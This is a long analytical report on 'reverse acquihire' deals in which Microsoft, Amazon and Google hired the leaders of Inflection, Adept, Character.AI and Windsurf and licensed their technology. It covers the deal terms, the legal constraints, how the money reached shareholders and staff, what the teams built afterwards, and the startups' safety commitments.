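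OpenAI and Windsurf were both willing, but they failed to finish a deal in more than two months before the deadline expired, reportedly because of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI with rights to use its intellectual property. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, Microsoft could have claimed access to Windsurf's technology. Windsurf had an obvious reason to object, because Microsoft sells a competing coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

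Reports differ on how much this mattered. Bloomberg reported that the sale collapsed because Windsurf wanted to keep Microsoft from getting access, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* gives Microsoft's rights as only part of the reason. Microsoft and OpenAI were already in a wider dispute over OpenAI's plan to move away from its nonprofit structure and Microsoft's control of its computing resources. OpenAI's executives had reportedly considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster*. It was therefore a bad time to ask Microsoft to agree to an exception for Windsurf. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources, and OpenAI publicly confirmed only that its exclusivity had ended.

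Microsoft's rights were a significant obstacle because they applied to OpenAI as a company, and so could extend to whatever OpenAI bought, even without an agreement between Microsoft and Windsurf. In a 2026 revision of the partnership, Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

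A deal with Google avoided the problem because Microsoft had no comparable rights over Google's technology, and Windsurf would keep its own. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI apparently helped to stop OpenAI's $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, but it did not bind Windsurf's leaders, who could still take jobs at Google.

### Windsurf's deals with Google and Cognition, July 2025

Google and Windsurf announced their deal on 11 July 2025, the same day it became public that OpenAI had lost its exclusivity. Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research and development team joined Google DeepMind to work on "agentic coding", in which an AI system programs with little supervision.

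Reports disagree about how many Windsurf employees Google hired. Reuters described them as some of the research and development staff, while The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* described them as much of the team. According to Entrepreneur, most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed, so Google must have hired fewer than 125. The number was probably much smaller, because even The Decoder's broader description covers only research and development.

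Google received a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology. It paid $2.4 billion in licence fees and took no stake or controlling interest in the startup, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal to advance AI coding* (2025). The Information reported the same total but said it also covered several years of pay for the people who moved, according to The Decoder. If so, the licence itself cost less than $2.4 billion, and the total would not be directly comparable with the $650 million that Microsoft paid Inflection, which excluded staff pay.

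Google paid up to four-fifths of what OpenAI had offered for all of Windsurf. It hired the two founders and part of the technical team, and received a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's technology. OpenAI would also have owned the code, the brand and the customer contracts, and would have employed the rest of the staff.

These two prices offer the closest comparison in any of the four deals between buying a company and hiring its leaders. They suggest that most of Windsurf's value to a large AI company lay in its leaders and the licence. The comparison is limited because OpenAI never completed its purchase, and Google may also have been paying to keep the team away from a rival.

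Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive. The startup said it would stay independent and focus on its business clients, as Inflection and Adept had said the year before.

Windsurf remained independent for three days. On 14 July, Cognition, the startup that makes the AI coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what was left of it. In a letter, US senators later described this as a purchase of the company's "remaining parts" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Cognition's deal was an ordinary acquisition that included both the business and the employees who had stayed.

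Because Google took a non-exclusive licence, Windsurf still had technology to sell. Kazimirov argues that a startup that keeps its technology could become a threat again, so the hiring firm has to restrain it with a licence. An exclusive licence would do this effectively, since the startup could no longer offer the technology to anyone else. A competitor in coding tools owned Windsurf's technology within days, which suggests that Google was not trying to keep it from others, or at least did not pay for exclusivity. Google could presumably keep using its copy, because selling a company does not normally cancel licences it has already granted.

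### How few people had to move

The table compares the four deals. The Inflection licence fee is the only part of any price that the companies have confirmed.

| Deal | Share of staff who moved | Non-exclusive licence | Reported price | Fate of the remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Almost all of about 70 | Technology for foundation models and chatbots | About $650 million for licence and waiver; licence fee confirmed | Continued under new managers, selling to businesses |
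| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About two-thirds, or perhaps 40 people | Agent technology, models and a few datasets | Roughly $440 million, estimated from unnamed sources | Continued with about 20 people, building agents for businesses |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | A fifth to a quarter of about 130 | Current language-model technology | About $2.7 billion, from unnamed sources | Kept its chatbot service and planned to use other developers' models |
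| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | A minority of about 250 | Some of its technology | About $2.4 billion, from unnamed sources; may include staff pay | Bought by Cognition three days later |

The share of staff who moved fell from nearly everyone at Inflection to a quarter or less at Character.AI. The number of people who moved varied much less. Up to 70 went from Inflection to Microsoft, about 40 from Adept to Amazon and about 32 from Character.AI to Google. The falling share is therefore weak evidence that the hiring firms learned to take fewer people. Character.AI's share is low partly because the company was larger and Google did not need the people who ran its popular service.

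The share of staff hired also depended on what the hiring firm planned to do. Microsoft was setting up a new division and took Inflection's supporting staff along with its engineers. Amazon wanted people to train models and build agents. Google was adding specialists to DeepMind, its large research organisation. The two groups it hired could be small because the company already had colleagues, computing power and products for them to work with.

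The payments were not proportional to the number of people who moved. Dividing the reported payments by that number gives about $9 million a person for Inflection, $11 million for Adept and $84 million for Character.AI. Much of the money went to investors, and the figures for Adept and Character.AI come from unnamed sources. By these figures, Google spent far more per person than Microsoft or Amazon. Character.AI's popularity with users might explain some of the difference, because its investors would have expected a better return than Adept's, although Google did not take over the service.

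It is unclear how small the group hired from Character.AI could have been. If Shazeer's return was the main reason for Google's payment, as the Journal reported, Google might have made the deal for him alone. But it also hired De Freitas and about thirty researchers, either because it valued a group that already knew how to work together or because Shazeer wanted to bring them. The published terms don't show which. At Windsurf, Google hired the chief executive, his co-founder and part of one team, but not the people who sold the product and served its customers.

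Two of Adept's founders, Vaswani and Parmar, resigned without any deal to start Essential AI, and Adept carried on for another year and a half with most of its founders and its money. Unlike individual resignations, the hiring firms' payments let leaders and their closest colleagues move at the same time and keep using what they had built. About thirty to seventy people moved in each of the three deals for which a number can be estimated.

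## Who could have refused these deals?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google needed consent from several groups. Employees decided whether to accept the job offers, directors whether to grant the licence and the waiver, and investors whether to give up their claims. Few people had both the power to stop a deal and a reason to do so.

### Employees

All four startups were based in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the California Supreme Court declined to make an exception for narrow restraints. Since 2024 a further section has made such clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. The main exception lets owners who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete. Microsoft could therefore have held Suleyman to such a promise if it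 had bought Inflection, but Inflection could not do so as his employer.

Trade secret law protects information but leaves people free to change jobs. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and a similar California statute, a company can sue over information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights, private code and unpublished training methods can qualify. A departing engineer may not copy them or use a secret method from memory, but may use general skill and experience. Under the federal Act, a judge cannot forbid someone to take a job. The judge can place conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because the person knows one.

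Founders run a greater risk than engineers, because a company's officers owe it loyalty until they resign. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law publisher secretly helped a competitor recruit his staff. The California Supreme Court held both him and the competitor liable.

A large company could therefore have hired these startups' engineers one at a time without anyone's permission. Hiring a chief executive with his team and putting them straight back to the same work was riskier. The licence and the waiver removed most of that risk. The CMA found that Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft under arrangements that let them keep using their know-how.

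An employee could turn down an offer, as some at Inflection did, but could not stop the deal. Employees who received no offer had no say. Kazimirov suggests that founders and staff sign a non-binding agreement not to leave for a large company unless everyone leaves together or the remaining company has a workable long-term plan. He expects founders who broke it to have trouble recruiting for their next company.

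### Directors

The startup's board had to approve the licence and the waiver, because the licence let another company use the startup's technology and the waiver gave up its right to sue. The board probably did not need the stockholder vote that Delaware requires for a sale of substantially all assets, since the startup still owned its technology afterwards. The directors' duty to seek the best price in a sale of control probably did not apply either, because nobody bought control of the company.

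Directors still owe general duties to the company and its stockholders. Delaware judges normally defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in a decision. If most of the board has a conflict of interest, judges apply a stricter test called entire fairness, which requires the directors to show that both the process and the price were fair.

Reverse acquihires easily create conflicts of interest for directors. A founder on the board may be about to take a well-paid job with the other company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns boards to consider stockholders' interests with particular care in that case. A director from a venture capital fund may favour a deal that returns the fund's money and leaves nothing for ordinary shareholders. At Inflection, the chief executive was about to join Microsoft, and Hoffman sat on both companies' boards.

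A conflicted board can still win in court. The board of Trados, a software company, sold it in 2005 for $60 million. Preferred shareholders, who are paid first in a sale, were entitled to $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for ordinary shareholders. But the board had promised managers a bonus for achieving a sale. The bonus took the first $7.8 million, leaving $52.2 million for the preferred shareholders and nothing for the ordinary shareholders. In 2013 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent, but held that they had breached no duty because the ordinary shares had been worthless before the sale. The court wrote that the ordinary shareholders had received "the substantial equivalent in value of what they had before" (quoted in *Does Trados Matter*, 2020).

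The Delaware Court of Chancery considered a similar calculation in *Jacobs v. Akademos, Inc.* (2024). A fund would put more money into a struggling company only if it could own all the shares. The deal valued the company at $12.5 million, but ordinary shareholders would have received nothing unless the value reached $40 million. The fund had not made its offer conditional on approval by an independent committee and by the unaffiliated shareholders. The court was persuaded by the directors' explanation that the company could not afford that process.

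Directors who approved a reverse acquihire could use the same reasoning. If they had refused, the founders might have resigned anyway, leaving the company without the cash from the deal and with technology that soon goes out of date without a capable team. A judge would probably conclude that accepting the payment served stockholders better.

The Inflection board was in a somewhat stronger position than this suggests. Microsoft made its job offers conditional on the waiver, so the board could have stopped them by refusing to sign, at least in the form Microsoft had planned. It would then have kept a chief executive who wanted to work elsewhere and a chatbot that did not make money.

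### Investors, lenders and the public

Venture investors have more power than ordinary shareholders because they negotiate for it when they invest. Open Casebook's *Term Sheets*, a law teaching text, lists board seats, voting rights and negative covenants among the usual terms. Negative covenants are promises by the company not to take certain steps, often without the investors' consent. It also lists the liquidation preference, the right of preferred shareholders to receive their money before ordinary shareholders in a merger or similar event.

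Under the standard US model charter for venture-backed companies, the preference also applies to a sale or an exclusive licence of substantially all of a company's assets. That wording doesn't cover a non-exclusive licence. The fee goes to the startup, and investors get none of it unless the startup does something further, such as buying back their shares or paying a dividend. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, warns in a blog post that some buyers avoid the preference altogether by paying senior staff directly. The post is marketing, but the risk exists because the hiring firm decides how to split its money between the startup and the people it hires.

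The hiring firms also had reason to want investors' agreement, because a waiver signed by a startup's shareholders reduces the hiring firm's risk of being sued. When Amazon bought the self-driving car company Zoox for $1.3 billion in 2020, the first $1.07 billion went to holders of Zoox's notes and preferred shares, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Ordinary shareholders, who received little, sued Zoox's directors and officers for breach of duty and Amazon for aiding that breach, as Chancellor McCormick explains in *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson*.

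Investors could have held out, but they had little reason to. They were offered money for shares that might soon be worth much less, and some expected to deal with the same companies again. The venture firm Greylock, for example, was the main backer of Inflection and had also invested in Adept, according to Broughman and colleagues.

Lenders can have a veto too. Wilson Sonsini advises startups to check whether their loan agreements prohibit an acquihire or require the lender's consent. Inflection had a line of credit from Microsoft, the same firm that was hiring its staff.

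Because Inflection was a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also let its stockholders sue directors for failing to balance the company's public benefit with its financial interests, but only if those suing owned at least 2% of the shares between them. At Inflection's last valuation, 2% was worth about $80 million. Informed and disinterested directors meet the balancing requirement unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision.

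The people a public benefit is meant to help cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough stock. Pi's users had no claim, although Inflection's purpose included improving human well-being. The stockholders most likely to own enough were the large investors, who were receiving money from the deal. The CMA describes the waiver as covering claims against Microsoft over the hiring, so a suit against Inflection's own directors may still have been possible.

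Customers and users had no vote on the deals. They could enforce any contracts they had, or leave. Only the competition authorities could act on behalf of the public, and none of the hiring firms waited for their approval.

### How a licence fee reaches shareholders

To see how the money is divided, suppose investors have put $200 million into a startup for preferred shares that make up 40% of the company. They can take back their $200 million or receive 40% of any payout, whichever is more. The founders own 30% and the other employees own 30%, in ordinary shares and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). This example ignores the price employees pay to use their options. The firm hiring the startup's staff pays a licence fee. The startup keeps $20 million to stay in business and distributes the rest as if the company had been sold.

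| Licence fee | Amount distributed | Investors | Founders | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $220 million | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $320 million | $300 million | $200 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $620 million | $600 million | $240 million | $180 million | $180 million |

At the highest fee, the investors do better by giving up their preference and taking 40%.

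The hiring firm also pays the people it hires, and that money never passes through the startup. Suppose the firm is willing to spend $400 million in total. It could pay a fee of $320 million and set aside $80 million for the new staff, or pay a fee of $220 million and set aside $180 million. The investors receive $200 million either way, so they have no financial reason to object to the lower fee. The founders lose $50 million on their shares but share a staff pool that is $100 million larger. Employees lose the other $50 million on their shares, and those who stay behind get nothing from the pool. Investors' consent therefore does little to protect ordinary employees.

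Lawyers call a payment made before the investors' preference, such as the Trados bonus, a carve-out. Farrell Fritz's *Management and Common Stockholder Resistance to Acquisitions* presents carve-outs as a way to overcome opposition from managers whose shares would yield nothing. In a reverse acquihire, a generous job offer can also overcome that opposition.

### What investors and staff received

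Inflection's investors had put in about $1.5 billion and reportedly got back slightly more than that, although Microsoft paid only about $650 million. Some of the 2023 investment was in cloud credit, and Inflection may also have returned unspent cash, but neither company has published how the payouts were calculated. Broughman and colleagues write that Inflection used Microsoft's money to pay off its investors, including Greylock. The amount that went to ordinary shareholders is not public.

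Accounts of Adept's price differ. Albergotti's figures imply a total of roughly $440 million, while Broughman and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that put the licence fee at about $330 million. Both could be right if Adept also returned unspent cash to its investors. The investors got their money back but made no profit, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fridman. If they had the usual preference, little or nothing was probably left for Adept's ordinary shareholders.

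Character.AI's shareholders did much better. According to the Journal report quoted by Broughman and colleagues, Google's money bought shares from investors and employees and funded the company's continued operations. Broughman and colleagues describe the result as a large secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sell their shares. Investors had put in $193 million, and the deal valued the company at a reported $2.5 billion. Even if the investors had first taken back all their money, most of the value would have remained for everyone who held shares.

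Windsurf's employees had expected OpenAI to buy the whole company for $3 billion, which would have given them a chance to be paid for their shares. Google instead hired the founders and part of the technical team. Neither company has disclosed how the $2.4 billion was divided. Some employees who stayed complained that they had received little or nothing, and others in the industry criticised the founders for leaving them. Fridman recounts that three weeks later, Bloomberg quoted a venture capitalist who said that in such deals the buyer and the founder decide who is essential and "everyone else is left back on the ghost ship".

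Cognition settled part of this dispute when it bought the rest of Windsurf. It announced that all remaining employees would share in the proceeds and keep all the shares they had earned so far, without the usual waiting period. The other three startups had no second buyer to do this for their employees.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the deals affect more than the people left behind. Employees accept the risk of joining a startup partly because they hope to be paid when someone buys it. Without that incentive, the group says, they will choose safer jobs at companies that already dominate the industry. Fewer will also have the money to start their own companies.

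### Payoff or rescue?

Broughman and colleagues argue in their article *No Exit* that the licence fee is really a way to pay off a startup's investors, replacing the payment that shareholders receive in an ordinary acquihire. They doubt that many other firms would want a licence to the technology without the people who know how to use it.

In their view, the investors needed this because US competition authorities had made it harder for large technology companies to buy startups. They use a simple model to show what investors lose. A startup can be sold, go public, or stay private. The values of a sale and of a public offering are uncertain, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − σ and V + σ, where V is the average and σ measures the spread. The value of staying private is known in advance and lies between V − σ and V. The startup eventually chooses whichever option is worth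 most.

If a sale becomes impossible, the startup's expected value falls by between σ/6 and σ/3. The loss is smallest when staying private is worth as much as the average public offering. For example, if V is $1 billion and σ is $600 million, the startup loses between $100 million and $200 million. Investors would then demand a larger share for the same money, and some startups would not be funded.

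The model explains why founders and investors would welcome a substitute for a sale, but whether these licence fees were one depends on the deals themselves. Fridman compares the fees with publicly reported AI licences since 2020, which cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and with major drug licences, for which the highest upfront fee was $240 million as of 2018. The AI licences were for data, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a startup's entire technology. The timing is better evidence, since each licence coincided with the departure of the startup's leaders, and much of the money went to shareholders.

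Competition on the Merits attributes the licences to the engineers' need to keep working with the startup's code and tools. That need explains why a hiring firm would want a licence, but not why it would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for one.

Another defence is that such deals rescue startups that could not continue alone. Broughman and colleagues accept this for ordinary acquihires of startups that would otherwise close, because founders and staff get jobs, investors get some money and competition does not suffer. They reject it for the 2024 deals because those startups were not about to close, although they acknowledge that Adept's founders were reportedly tired of raising money. Competition on the Merits defends reverse acquihires without relying on the rescue argument, saying that large firms used to wait for startups to get into trouble but now go looking for scarce talent.

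The evidence on Inflection is mixed. The CMA concluded that Inflection would have had significant difficulty winning customers from competitors and achieving its plans. But it received no evidence that it should compare the deal with anything other than Inflection carrying on as before. Microsoft had a reason not to argue that Inflection was failing, because it was telling the CMA that Inflection still controlled its own products and technology.

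The rescue argument seems to fit some deals better than others. Microsoft and Amazon each paid less than half of the startup's last valuation, which suggests that both startups had lost much of their appeal to investors. Adept, Amazon's target, had already been looking for a buyer. The argument seems weaker for Google's deals. Google paid far more than Character.AI's last valuation, and what remained of Windsurf found another buyer within three days. Of the three 2024 deals, Kazimirov considers Google's with Character.AI the most likely to harm competition, followed by Microsoft's and then Amazon's.

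Adept and Inflection both continued in a smaller form after their leaders left, and they might have done so without a deal. They probably could not have afforded to keep training models that competed with the best. The hiring firms' money repaid the investors but did not change that, and the researchers who wanted to keep building such models went to companies that could pay for the training.

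## How much of each lab's capability moved, and did it last?

By December 2026, almost three years had passed since Inflection's team joined Microsoft, and seventeen months since Windsurf's group joined Google. What the teams built, how long they stayed and how the remaining companies fared are evidence of whether the hiring firms gained the startups' capability. Capability here means the ability to build and improve the kind of models or products the startup had been working on. The evidence is rough because the hiring firms placed the teams inside much larger organisations and have disclosed little about who built what.

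### What the teams built at their new employers

The people moved within days, but the first public results took longer, from four months for Windsurf's group to seventeen for Inflection's.

In November 2025, Google launched Antigravity, a coding tool in which several AI agents plan, write and test software at the same time while a developer supervises. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's former chief executive, leads the product. He is also responsible for building Windsurf's coding methods into Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Financial Express' *Meet Varun Mohan, the Indian-origin AI founder*. Google released a second version of Antigravity in May 2026. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), published on Google's site on 30 November, still named Mohan as Antigravity's lead.

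Amazon put Adept's David Luan in charge of a new research lab in San Francisco, the AGI Lab. In March 2025, nine months after hiring Adept's group, Amazon presented Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Adept had been trying to build much the same thing. When Luan resigned in February 2026, he wrote that the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept", according to Mint's *Who is David Luan*. He named Hertz and 1Password among the customers and said that Nova Act had reached the top of agent leaderboards. He had reason to praise his own lab, but no obvious reason to credit Adept with methods developed at Amazon.

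Microsoft AI, the division that Inflection's team joined, released its first models, a speech generator and a language model called MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Until then, Microsoft's products had relied mostly on OpenAI's models. The team may have been slow partly because Suleyman was also running Copilot, Bing and Edge, but Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was also a factor. A revised contract, announced in the autumn of 2025, allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, and Suleyman said this made it possible to set up a "superintelligence" team, according to Mint's *Microsoft lays out ambitious AI vision, free from OpenAI*. The earlier contract had therefore limited the most ambitious work that Inflection's former staff could do, but it had not stopped them from training models, since MAI-1-preview came out before the revision.

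Microsoft AI then released models more often. It issued seven in June 2026 and announced another group in November (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Microsoft claimed its new coding model, MAI Code 2, delivered 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*, these comparisons use selected benchmarks, and promotional discounts may explain some of the price advantage. The models are specialised, and one built for everyday coding will be weaker at difficult mathematics or science. Microsoft said it was still working on a general-purpose model to compete with the leading ones.

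Microsoft evidently has a working model-building group, but not all of it came from Inflection. The division had about 10,000 employees in 2025, while Inflection had about seventy before the deal. In March 2026 Microsoft recruited researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, including its former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the language-model researcher Hanna Hajishirzi, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

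The Character.AI group produced nothing that outsiders can identify as its own. Google made Noam Shazeer one of three technical leaders of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The Straits Times' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT’s OpenAI* says people credited him as a key figure in Gemini's progress in catching up with ChatGPT. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says that Google brought him back to improve its reasoning models and that these still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

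Google was largely recovering a capability it had lost when Shazeer resigned in 2021. Whatever he and his colleagues had learned from running a chatbot for millions of people was new to Google, but no public evidence shows how Gemini benefited from it.

### What the licensed technology added

A hiring firm can copy model weights as soon as a licence allows it, but they were probably the part of each deal that lost value fastest. Inflection-2.5 was competitive in March 2024, but in November 2025 Copilot still relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft AI was training new ones. Amazon's licence covered Adept's multimodal models, yet Luan credited Nova Act to Adept's training methods, not mentioning the company's finished models. These cases fit the CMA's view that AI technology soon loses its competitive value without a capable team to develop it.

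Methods lasted longer, but their value is also the hardest to divide between the licence and the people. A training recipe consists partly of code and written records, which Adept owned, and partly of the judgment of researchers who know why each step is there. Amazon got both through the licence and the hires. Without the team, Amazon's other engineers would have had to work out how to use the code and records themselves.

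In *Was ist Google Antigravity?*, the German web magazine Dr. Web compared Antigravity with Cascade, Windsurf's coding agent, and recognised Cascade's style in the way Antigravity plans its work and controls a web browser. The resemblance doesn't prove that Google used Windsurf's code, because the same engineers might have designed a similar product from scratch. The licence would have protected Google in either case. Dr. Web also points out that Google tied Antigravity closely to Gemini, which Windsurf could not have done as an outside company, so part of what made the product work was already Google's.

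The hiring firms also supplied far more computing power, so a better model from a former startup team may owe more to its new employer's chips than to what the team brought with it. The results show that the teams could continue their work after moving, but not how much the deal itself contributed to each result.

### Departures and closures

A company that hires people to gain a capability can lose it when they resign. Luan stayed at Amazon for about twenty months. He said he was leaving to start something new and wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Other Adept founders who had moved to Amazon had already left, according to Mint.

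Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive who took over Luan's role, had a narrower view of what the company should build. In July 2026, about two years after the Adept deal, Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation and closed the AGI Lab. It also stopped developing most of its Nova models to concentrate on one new flagship (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Nova Act, which came out of the hired team's work, remained in active use after the lab closed, according to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*.

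The closure is not clear evidence that the Adept group had failed. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon cuts jobs within artificial intelligence team* reports that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs across the company in ten months, and that a spokesperson said building large models remained a priority. Amazon also kept some of the capability it gained through another reverse acquihire. Pieter Abbeel, who joined through the Covariant deal in August 2024, was leading work on the new flagship model.

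On 17 June 2026, less than two years after Google's reported $2.7 billion deal, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He was to study methods for building models there, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026). The Straits Times mentions no licence or payment to Google in connection with the move. If there was none, OpenAI hired him through ordinary recruitment, though without the thirty colleagues and the licence that Google had also received.

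Dean and Vinyals left in August to found a startup, Discovery Loop, so all three of Gemini's technical leaders had gone within about two months. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* reports that the next flagship Gemini model had by then missed its planned June launch, but gives no evidence that Shazeer's departure caused the delay. Google still released the new generation, Gemini 4, and by November was promoting Antigravity with it. Google was evidently large enough to continue without Shazeer, whose return had been the main reason for the Character.AI deal. Character.AI, a startup of 130 people, had been less able to do so, and stopped trying to build leading models after he left.

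Microsoft kept Suleyman but changed his job. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of Copilot, and Suleyman moved to developing models full time. Two years after Microsoft hired a team that specialised in consumer chatbots, its own consumer chatbot was far behind. Copilot's app had about 6 million daily users in February, against 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*.

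The figures only partly explain the change. Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026) reports that Microsoft had been preparing it for about nine months and that the new OpenAI contract made it possible. Copilot also had problems before Suleyman took it over. Still, the Inflection capability that lasted at Microsoft seems to have been model building, and Inflection's team did not bring a large consumer audience with it.

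Inflection's managers retained influence over how Microsoft builds those models. Later in 2026 the researcher John Langford resigned after Microsoft moved his group, AI Frontiers, into Microsoft AI. He blamed the "ex-Inflection leadership", whose philosophy he described as "scaling, and aggressively not research", meaning that they preferred training larger models on more data to exploring new research directions. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* says Microsoft had not responded publicly. Langford was on the losing side of a dispute, so his description may be unfair. But it is evidence that the people who came from Inflection still set the division's approach more than two years later, and that an older Microsoft research group had to adapt to them.

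Mohan's group at Google shows the fewest signs of breaking up, though it has also had the least time. But its work did not solve Google's problem with coding. In August 2026, a year after the Windsurf deal, Google was in talks to spend more than $1.5 billion on a deal with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), which cites a Business Insider report based on unnamed sources, describes the deal as a way for Google to catch up. In a field that improves this quickly, a newly acquired capability can become insufficient within a year, even if everyone stays.

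| Startup and hiring firm | First result after the move | Leader's position in late 2026 | The remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | Speech and language models, after 17 months | Suleyman still leads Microsoft AI's model development, but no longer runs Copilot | Sells to businesses; limited free use of Pi |
| Adept, Amazon | Nova Act, after 9 months | Luan has left, and Amazon has closed his lab | Continued with about 20 people; little public trace since |
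| Character.AI, Google | No separate product; Shazeer co-led Gemini | Shazeer has left for OpenAI | Kept its chatbot service and gave up building its own leading models |
| Windsurf, Google | Antigravity, after 4 months | Mohan still leads Antigravity | Part of Cognition, which has merged the product into its own |

### What the remaining companies could still do

Users, brands and customer contracts mostly stayed with the original companies, so they still had something to run. But running a chatbot costs money every day, and the people best able to improve it had left.

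In August 2024, five months after the deal, Inflection limited free use of its chatbot, Pi, to control costs. That autumn it launched a product for businesses, and its chief executive, Sean White, said the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. Its new team could adapt existing models for customers, but the company did not regain the ambition or computing power to compete with the largest labs in training models, which it had already struggled to do before Microsoft's offer.

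Character.AI made a similar change from a stronger position, with a large audience and new money from Google. Its users came for the characters that they and others had created, and the company could keep those while replacing its own models with freely available ones. Its consumer product therefore depended much less on the departed researchers than its model research did.

The claim that the hiring firm obtained the startup's capability is probably closest to true for Adept. Adept had neither a large audience nor a second buyer, and Amazon could spend far more on applying Adept's training methods. By February 2026 Mint was describing Adept as a startup that Amazon had acquired, which was legally wrong but suggests that the remaining company had little public presence.

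Windsurf is the best evidence against that claim. Verdict's *Cognition AI to acquire Windsurf* reports that when Cognition bought what was left of the company in July 2025, Windsurf still had its engineering, product and sales teams, more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions). These are Cognition's figures, but if they are accurate, the business still worked without the founders and researchers who had gone to Google.

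Cognition needed that business. Its own agent, Devin, had attracted wide attention in 2024 as an autonomous software engineer, but it completed only three of twenty real tasks in an outside test. Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how Windsurf gave Cognition a product that programmers controlled themselves, alongside the more independent Devin. The purchase more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue, and revenue from business customers grew by more than another 30% in the next seven weeks.

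In December 2026 Cognition (2026) announced that investors had valued it at $78 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year. The announcement is mainly about Devin, so Windsurf's contribution is unclear. But the part of Windsurf that Google left behind clearly had considerable value, and it kept that value under Cognition, which had capable engineers of its own. What remained of Inflection and Adept had to rebuild their engineering teams from a much smaller base.

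In June 2026 Cognition merged Windsurf with Devin and renamed the result Devin Desktop. *Test de Devin Desktop (ex Windsurf)*, a review by the French technology site JDN, found Cascade still available as one of three agents, but a newer agent had replaced it as the default, and the reviewer expected Cognition to remove Cascade within months. Google, which had only a licence and some of the staff, was meanwhile selling a tool that reminded reviewers of Cascade.

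## Did the labs' safety commitments and legal liabilities follow their staff?

Inflection made public safety promises before its team left for Microsoft, so of the four startups it came closest to having binding safety commitments. Character.AI had made no comparable promises, but families sued it and Google over harm to children who used its chatbots. Neither startup had promised to stop work under conditions an outsider could enforce, so the two cases show only what happened to weaker obligations when the staff moved.

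### What Inflection had promised

Inflection made its first promise through its legal form as a public benefit corporation. The company said its purpose was to improve human well-being and productivity, respect individual freedoms, work for the common good and spread the benefits of its products widely among current and future generations. The founders called the form "a modest step in the right direction" and admitted that it did not solve all the problems of ordinary corporations.

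This purpose bound Inflection and its directors, but it set no conditions under which the company had to stop training a model or hold back a release. Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, did not become subject to it by hiring Inflection's staff or licensing its technology. Only stockholders with a large enough holding could have sued over it. The wording was so broad that Suleyman could plausibly have said he was pursuing the same benefit at Microsoft, where he was still building a consumer assistant.

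In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. None of them promised to stop developing a model. Engineers who moved from Inflection to Microsoft in March 2024 therefore joined a company that had made the same commitments.

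Inflection came closest to a pause commitment in May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left. On the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Inflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

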